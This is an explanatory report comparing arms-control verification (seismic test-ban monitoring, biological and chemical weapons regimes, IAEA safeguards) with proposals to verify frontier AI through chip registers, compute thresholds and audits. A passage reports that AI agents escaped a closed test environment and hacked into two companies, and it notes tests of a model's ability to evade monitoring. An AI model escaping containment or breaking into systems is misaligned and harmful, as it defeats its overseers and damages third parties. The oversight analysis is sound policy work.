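NORSAR's NORESS array, which opened in 1985, had 25 seismometers within a few kilometres of one another and so could in principle improve the ratio fivefold. It could also locate an event on its own, using the differences in arrival time across the array to find the direction and the delay between two kinds of wave to find the distance. If the faster wave travels at 8 kilometres a second and the slower one at 3.5, a delay of 100 seconds puts the source about 620 kilometres away. In an early trial with only six seismometers, half the locations fell within 30 kilometres of those calculated by the whole Nordic network, which were themselves uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres.

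The most useful failures came in the second test, in which all four data centres were supposed to analyse the same data and agree on a list of events. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had come from all four. More than half of the 65,000 signals that stations reported matched no event, and about a fifth arrived after the deadline. Around half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and few were in Africa or South America. The group concluded that a treaty should have one data centre. It also admitted that it had not yet worked on how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the question that mattered most to governments.

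The United States hosted and funded the single data centre for the third test. The centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Ringdal and colleagues count 60 participating countries, while Console says more than 50. The centre catalogued 99,212 events over five years. Scientists from many countries took turns working there, and some later moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

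### From the group's design to a treaty

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994, when Russia and the United States had already suspended testing. The negotiators already had a design for a monitoring system that their own experts had helped to write, and those experts often sat in the delegations. They adopted the design's main features: primary stations that transmit continuously, auxiliary stations that send data on request, and one international data centre. Ringdal noted in a 1996 NORSAR paper that seismic monitoring was by far the most developed of the technologies under discussion, largely because of the expert group.

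The treaty provides for 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound under water, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples. The CTBTO, the organisation responsible for them, had certified 307 by July 2026, according to its *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The data centre in Vienna receives about 36 gigabytes a day, according to Console. The secretariat has 340 staff from 92 countries (CTBTO, 2025).

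The data centre gives member states the time, location and size of an event, but governments kept the final judgement on whether anyone has broken the treaty. This made the system easier to accept, since no international official could accuse a government. The arrangement also favours states with good seismologists of their own. NORSAR, for example, gives the Norwegian government detailed assessments that the secretariat has no mandate to provide.

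### What the network can and cannot detect

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude. For hard rock, like that at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a common formula is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton test registers at about 4.45 and a 150-kiloton test at about 6.1. The first number in the formula depends on the geology, and a mistake about it can turn into a political accusation.

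This happened in the 1980s, when American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed in 1974. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The two explosions had similar yields, but NORESS recorded the one in Nevada at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9. A second method, using a different type of wave, gave a reading consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues report that the controversy then ended. The scientists had the better method, but they could not have confirmed it so convincingly if the governments had not opened their test sites.

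North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and the network detected all of them. The first, in 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1, or roughly a third of a kiloton under the formula above. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. The network found no such gas after the second test, in 2009. The sixth, in 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, or some 160 kilotons, though estimates go up to 250 because the depth of the explosion also affects the reading. These results are good but incomplete evidence of what the system can do, because North Korea announced its tests and made little effort to hide them.

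A state that wanted to hide a test could set off the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. An American experiment in the 1960s reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.85 units of magnitude. With that reduction, a one-kiloton test would look like an event of magnitude 2.6, which mines and small earthquakes produce in large numbers. But it would be difficult to dig such a cavity secretly and keep the radioactive gas inside it. American scientists advising their government concluded in 2002 that a cheating state could not be confident of hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons.

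In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Available data from the treaty's network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", and that Russia and China deny the accusations against them.

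More stations would narrow the uncertainty, but inspectors at the site could settle it far more convincingly. The treaty allows inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve, but only after it enters into force. In the meantime, the Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* also favours voluntary visits. Drawing on cases under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, it argues that states can build confidence in private more easily than they can resolve an accusation in public.

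### Why the test-ban treaty is not in force

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In the summer of 1996 India blocked the draft test ban treaty. It had called for an end to testing since 1954, but it objected that the draft set no timetable for the existing nuclear powers to disarm and would let them keep improving their weapons without explosions.

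India also objected to the clause on entry into force, which requires 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. These states took part in the conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and the United Kingdom had insisted on a formula that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India called the requirement an infringement of its sovereignty.

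The conference ended its talks in August without agreement. Its treaties normally went to the UN General Assembly only after the conference had adopted them, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) explains. This time Australia took the text directly to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

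The change of forum got around India's veto on the text but did not remove India from the list of 44. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and Pakistan followed within weeks. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads and that other countries could hide small tests. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, on the grounds that the United States had never ratified.

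As of July 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO. The treaty still lacked ratification from nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which had signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which had not.

The treaty has nonetheless had an effect. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before it opened for signature, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea are confirmed to have tested since. Other causes also contributed to the decline, such as the end of the Cold War and computer simulation, which reduced the need to test. The monitoring system depends on government funding, even though the treaty is not yet in force. In August 2026 the EU warned about funding problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications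 as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

### VEREX and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

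In September 1991 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts to assess possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. It examined 21 measures. Some could be carried out remotely, such as government declarations, satellite imaging and reviews of scientific publications. Others would require entry to a site, where inspectors might interview staff, audit records, take samples or install instruments. For each measure the experts asked how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how much it would endanger commercial secrets.

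The experts in the biological weapons talks concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some measures would be more useful in combination. For example, a declaration gives inspectors something to compare with what they find on a visit, and an audit can show whether a plant has used far more growth medium than its stated output requires. The experts agreed that such measures could increase confidence in the convention to varying degrees.

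The biological weapons experts' finding was much weaker than what the seismologists could offer, mainly because biological weapons are harder to verify. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, but a state can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small vial in days and destroy the evidence about as fast. The convention also permits dangerous organisms in quantities suited to peaceful or protective purposes, so inspectors cannot show a violation from a laboratory result alone and have to judge what the organisms are for.

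VEREX also had less opportunity than the seismologists to learn from practice. Its members met for about eight weeks in total and ran no comparable worldwide trials. Several governments did rehearse inspections at their own facilities during the 1990s, but other states had to rely on those governments' accounts of how well the rehearsals had gone.

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, again under Tóth. By 2001 he had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare the facilities most relevant to the convention, including those for defence against biological attack. An international organisation would have visited some of them at random, and states could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

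On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that changes to it would not help. He argued that the protocol would neither catch nor deter a determined cheat, which could keep its weapons work out of declared facilities, and that visits could expose American biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. The United States also feared that some countries would use the protocol to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment. At a conference in December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The proposal surprised the other states, which suspended the conference for a year. When they returned, they agreed only on a programme of annual discussions.

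Supporters of the protocol, including European governments and many arms control researchers, replied that it would have made cheating harder, though nobody had expected it to prove that a country had no weapons. A state would have had to keep its weapons programme out of its declared facilities or risk a visit to them. Odd or incomplete declarations would also have given other governments reason to ask questions. The rules let a host country restrict what visitors saw, and chemical companies already accepted more intrusive inspections. Some supporters added that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits they now called ineffective. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including one that had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. To critics, this suggested that the administration mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny.

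The American objection about detection was largely sound, and VEREX's findings support it. But it shows only that the protocol would have missed some violations, and without the protocol the convention would have no inspections at all. The choice depended on whether partial transparency would be worth the loss of secrecy or would create false confidence, which the experts could not judge for governments. The American refusal may have spared other governments from having to decide. China, Iran and Russia, among others, still disputed parts of the text, so the protocol might have failed anyway.

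In December 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still meeting in December 2026. That month UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention had no means of verifying compliance and no permanent body to review scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus and has not been able to agree even on a scientific advisory body, which would be much less intrusive than inspections.

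Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and to equipment and supplies. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention, but did not say what data the system would use or who would provide it. Such a system could help analysts compare declarations with trade records and publications, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

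### Why chemical weapons were different

The Chemical Weapons Convention helps to separate the effect of technology from that of politics. Chemical plants, like biological ones, can serve both peaceful and military purposes, and the same Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty. Yet the conference completed it in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997. It required ratification by any 65 states, so no single government could block its entry into force.

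The Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states had to declare their stockpiles, and the inspectors watched them destroy the weapons. The United States had destroyed the last declared stocks by July 2023, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals on the treaty's lists.

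Chemical companies had also worried about their secrets, but they helped design the rules, and several countries held practice inspections at working plants during the negotiations. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with states that have not joined. American companies risked losing export sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify. In the adoption formula for safety standards, the trade restrictions gave companies a private benefit beyond the safety gain. The biological protocol offered the drug industry no comparable benefit.

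The two superpowers also no longer wanted most of their chemical weapons, and in 1990 they agreed between themselves to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. This probably mattered at least as much as the industry's support. The inspectorate has limits. Syria joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and gave it up, but investigators later found that its forces had gone on using chlorine and sarin. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no state did so in its first 28 years, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

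### What preparation could achieve without consent

CTBTO concludes from the test ban that expert groups should work on technical solutions even when diplomacy has stalled, because a shared understanding makes agreement easier later. Dahlman, who chaired the seismologists from 1983, cites the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which similarly hopes that scientific cooperation can build trust between states and so help bring about disarmament.

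The record better supports the claim that the expert group sped up the negotiations than the claim that it made governments willing to negotiate. When governments became willing in 1994, they had a tested design, a trained staff and a data centre about to open, and they finished the text in under three years. Without the group, they would probably have needed several more years and might have missed their chance, since relations between the great powers soon worsened. But governments became willing because the Cold War had ended, not because seismologists had cooperated for eighteen years. None of the nine missing states has since ratified because of improvements in the network.

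Technical work can also remove a particular objection, as it did in the argument over Soviet yields, but it can do little about an objection that has other motives behind it. The American senators who doubted the treaty's verification in 1999 also wanted to keep the option of testing, and India's complaint had nothing to do with seismology. Even the meaning of the ban is partly a political matter, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States has accused Russia of experiments that release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and seismic data cannot settle whether the ban should cover them.

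The seismologists had the advantage that seismic waves cross borders, so Norway could record Soviet tests without Soviet permission. A government that joined the network gave up little by sharing earthquake data, and it received everyone else's data in return. By contrast, most of the useful measures on VEREX's list required a government to let foreigners into its laboratories, and a state could defeat them by refusing. Political agreement has to come earlier when a method depends more on the cooperation of the party under suspicion.

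Most tests of frontier models depend on access granted by the company or its government. Without it, outsiders can question a public model over the internet, but they cannot test a model the company has kept to itself or see which safeguards it has removed for its own staff. Joint exercises between AI safety institutes can still help, as the 1984 and 1991 trials did in seismology, by finding where laboratories get different results and agreeing on methods before a treaty depends on them. These exercises will not by themselves get inspectors into a data centre. Nuclear safeguards are the main case in which states have accepted that kind of access as routine.

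## Nuclear safeguards and what an AI equivalent would have to measure

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five members keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The treaty gives no figure for how much missing material should cause alarm or how soon inspectors should notice, so the agency and its member states had to work that out afterwards.

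### How the agency turned the promise into numbers

The central figure in nuclear safeguards is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, values that an expert advisory group recommended in the 1970s. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.

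*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that these amounts allow for processing losses and are not critical masses, the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so a competent weapons designer could build a bomb with less than a significant quantity.

The IAEA also has timeliness goals for detecting a diversion of nuclear material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts. The estimates in the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested everything else.

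| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that had prepared everything could therefore finish the parts from stolen metal before the agency's deadline for detecting the theft. The agency may accept even longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

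The basic check is a material balance, much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator records everything that enters and leaves part of a plant, and periodically measures what is there. The interval is a year in most cases, as FDD (2017) notes. Inspectors verify the records and the stock, and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero at a reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that can be counted. It is rarely zero at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency expects an error of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation) at such plants, a figure it derived from operating experience in the 1970s.

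Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. It starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 590, so 10 kilograms are missing. That is more than a significant quantity. But an error of 1 per cent on 8 tonnes is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the inspectors cannot tell a theft from an inaccurate instrument. If they want a 95 per cent chance of catching a diversion and will tolerate false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error:

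3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

To detect the loss of a single significant quantity this way, they would need to measure to within 0.03 per cent. In 2003 Japan reported that its smaller Tokai plant was about 206 kilograms short over 25 years, then reduced the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating. Nobody found evidence of theft.

Operators can calculate the material balance more often. Over a month the same plant handles about 670 kilograms, so a 1 per cent measurement error is about 6.7 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity. However, an instrument that consistently reads slightly low will repeat that error every month, and someone could steal a small amount each time.

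Inspectors therefore try to make sure nobody can move material unnoticed between measurements. They put seals on containers, some with a fibre-optic loop that logs each opening, and install cameras and radiation detectors that keep working when inspectors are away. If a seal is broken, they remeasure the contents, because the break alone does not prove theft. They also have to consider that an operator might borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection or replace fuel with dummies.

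The model inspection agreement, which member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971, requires a plant's measurement system to match the latest international standards or be of equivalent quality. This makes otherwise voluntary standards binding on any state that signs. The agency also publishes target values for how accurately laboratories should measure, and it can update them as instruments improve without governments having to renegotiate the treaty.

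### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not entered. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries driving away with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

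Iraq had also started a crash effort in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors returned, but the war interrupted it.

The stocktaking had worked as designed, but it covered only the material that Iraq had declared. The agency had concentrated on checking that declarations were correct, although it also had the legal right to check that they were complete.

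In 1993 the agency began a reform programme. It could adopt some measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, so in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report on uranium mines, research related to nuclear fuel and factories that make enrichment equipment, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting.

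Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and analyse particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. In 2003, samples from an Iranian workshop contained enriched uranium, although Iran had denied using any nuclear material there.

The protocol is voluntary. Around 2021, 136 states had a protocol in force, according to an IAEA text posted by the American Nuclear Society. Iran applied the protocol for several years without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021. A state can also leave the treaty itself with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

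The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only through voluntary offers. Each country lists the facilities that inspectors may choose from and can withdraw material from inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular facilities and materials. For 2024, the agency concluded that the safeguarded items in those three countries had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It had no mandate to assess their weapons programmes.

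Trade gives other states a reason to cooperate. Since the 1970s, a group of exporting countries has kept a list of nuclear materials and equipment. Its members sell the listed items to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, so those states have to admit inspectors if they want to buy reactors and fuel from these exporters.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI systems would probably need an international inspection agency like the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month. Neither they nor Guterres specified what the inspectors would measure.

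The demand became more concrete in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development". On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives.

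The letter is only a few sentences long. Its signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause. They also did not specify what the tools would be or who would build them.

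According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people had signed the letter by the next day, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. In an early count, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz supported the letter but also quoted a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought it played down the risk of human extinction. The letter's vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but it also meant that the technical work still had to start with deciding what to count.

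### Counting chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and large data centres need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the argument that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

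An inspectorate could keep a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, and then count a sample. Chips resemble fuel assemblies in this respect, so the balance should come to zero. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

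Chips could also help confirm their location by answering a coded signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That is accurate enough to show that the chip has not been moved to another continent.

Like nuclear inspections in Iraq, a chip register would miss whatever was not declared, such as smuggled chips or the output of a secret factory. Companies have already bought millions of unregistered chips. Inspectors would need access to customs records, power data and chipmakers' accounts, much as the Additional Protocol extended nuclear inspections beyond nuclear material.

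### Thresholds for training runs

Owning chips is not dangerous in itself, so most treaty proposals instead set a limit on the computing used to train a single model. Developers can estimate it as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

where the parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion units of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula covers only the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

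Scholefield and colleagues compared treaty proposals by Miotti and Wasil, Bilge, Trager and others, and the campaign group PauseAI with the thresholds in actual or attempted legislation, and found little agreement on the right limit. The last column below is a rough calculation for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
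|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Less than one |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order; a California bill that the governor vetoed | 29,000 |

Someone could break the treaty with a single chip in a month if the lowest limit applied, and no inspectorate could watch every chip. Inspectors would only have to watch large data centres under the highest limit, but they would miss a lot.

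In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on how the company trains its models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. A treaty that covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have exempted some of the most capable models in the world.

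Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used in the company's training runs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This suggests that governments cannot rely on estimates made without access to a company's records. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

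The disclosure prompted an online argument about treaties in general. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, since smaller unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the year's models, so the strongest could still have used more. Both points can be true, because the most capable model at a given time may need a very large cluster, but later models can match it with far less computing.

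Lowering the threshold would help only for a limited time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a threshold T would have to fall to T ÷ gᵗ after t years to keep covering models with that capability. If g is 3, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 10²⁴ in two years. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the limit at least once a year, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest every couple of months. The IAEA has not had this problem with plutonium, because the physics of a bomb does not change.

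In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as more computing. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Radar Digital reported that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks.

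### An account of all computing

Another approach is to count everything a company's chips do. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $140 million, or less than 2 per cent of that. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for the experiments that produce better methods.

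Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something close to a material balance:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of work and details such as the code and data involved.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, estimates how much capacity stood idle, and sorts the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not.
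3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as harmless.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In their example, a company that now spends 66 per cent of its computing on improving capabilities would cut that to 20 per cent and use much of the rest to serve customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also favours limits on research computing, and uses a model in which

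software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

According to this equation, a cut from 66 to 20 per cent would slow progress by about 40 per cent if labour stayed the same. The exponents are uncertain, and AI systems now do some of the labour, so the real effect could be quite different.

Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could cheat their basic scheme, for instance by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling research. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that is a share of all computing, a company with a million H100s could misreport about 20 million chip-hours every two weeks. Over seven weeks, the misreported chip-hours would be enough for a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations.

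The proposed account therefore has the same weakness as the plutonium plant's books, but how much this matters depends on its purpose. If the aim is to slow research in general, a company that reports 20 per cent and uses 26 has still slowed down a great deal. If the aim is to prevent any single run above a threshold, an unreported 6 per cent is far too much, and auditors would need some equivalent of nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras. They could, for example, rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of a logged job and check whether it gives the recorded result.

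### Testing capabilities

Since the danger comes from what a model can do, inspectors could also test its capabilities directly, but the results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by the UK's AI safety institute that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

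Righetti would rather run trials whose results would persuade a sceptical official, such as giving novices access to a model and measuring how far they get. Such trials are slow and expensive. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before going further. Inspectors would then not have to prove danger, but somebody would still have to decide what evidence is good enough.

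Anthropic now favours a combination of measures. Radar Digital lists tests of the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring and the share of AI development that AI itself carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how the company allocates its computing power, and in it the company promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A combination is harder to game than any one measure, but also harder to write into a treaty, because governments would have to agree how to weigh a good result on one measure against a bad one on another.

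### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often point out that software can be copied. A material balance can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from the stock, but a thief can copy a trained model and leave the original untouched. Supporters reply that bomb designs can be copied too, and that nuclear safeguards work by controlling the scarce physical ingredient, which for AI would be chips. This is a good answer for training, which takes a great many chips, but a weaker one for existing models, since running a stolen model takes far fewer. Inspectors also cannot recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

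Dual use is a less decisive objection, because enrichment plants can also serve both civilian and military purposes. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas nobody can tell from a chip's power consumption whether it is doing safety research or making the next model more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that this boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would count doubtful work towards the limit and ignore jobs that use little computing. The rule is sensible, although it would penalise some genuine safety research.

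Companies and governments also have secrets to protect. In November 2026 METR, an outside research group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after examining the company from the inside. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

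Nuclear inspectors have partly solved the problem of checking a process without exposing commercial secrets. A state may ask for a separate accounting area around a sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing how it works. An AI auditor could likewise check total chip-hours without reading the code. But to confirm what the computing was for, the auditor would have to see at least a sample of the jobs. Military work would be harder still to check, as even the model nuclear agreement lets states withdraw material from safeguards for uses such as submarine reactors.

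The lack of an agreed danger threshold is a more serious obstacle. The limits that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ by a factor of 100,000. The significant quantity is also a convention, and the IAEA did useful work with that imperfect number. But the experts who chose 8 kilograms knew from actual bombs that the answer lay within a fairly narrow range. AI researchers have no comparable evidence, and governments may be reluctant to accept costly limits based on a guess.

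The IAEA's strictest rules apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agreement would have to apply its strictest rules to those two countries, because they have most of the leading developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's proposals for American legislation, which include evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a law could give inspectors practice before any treaty, but it would not apply in China.

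The United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, as nuclear exporters do with reactors and fuel. That might persuade many countries that depend on imported chips, but it would have less effect on China as Chinese companies make more of their own. It also would not give anyone the right to inspect data centres in the United States.

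## The EU AI Act and the standards it waited for

Companies that sell AI in the European Union already have legal duties there, although no treaty yet lets foreign inspectors into an AI company. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that sells AI in the 27 member states, wherever it is headquartered. For risky uses, the Act sets general requirements and relies on European standards bodies for the technical detail. The standards were so late that in 2026 the EU postponed these requirements by 12 to 16 months.

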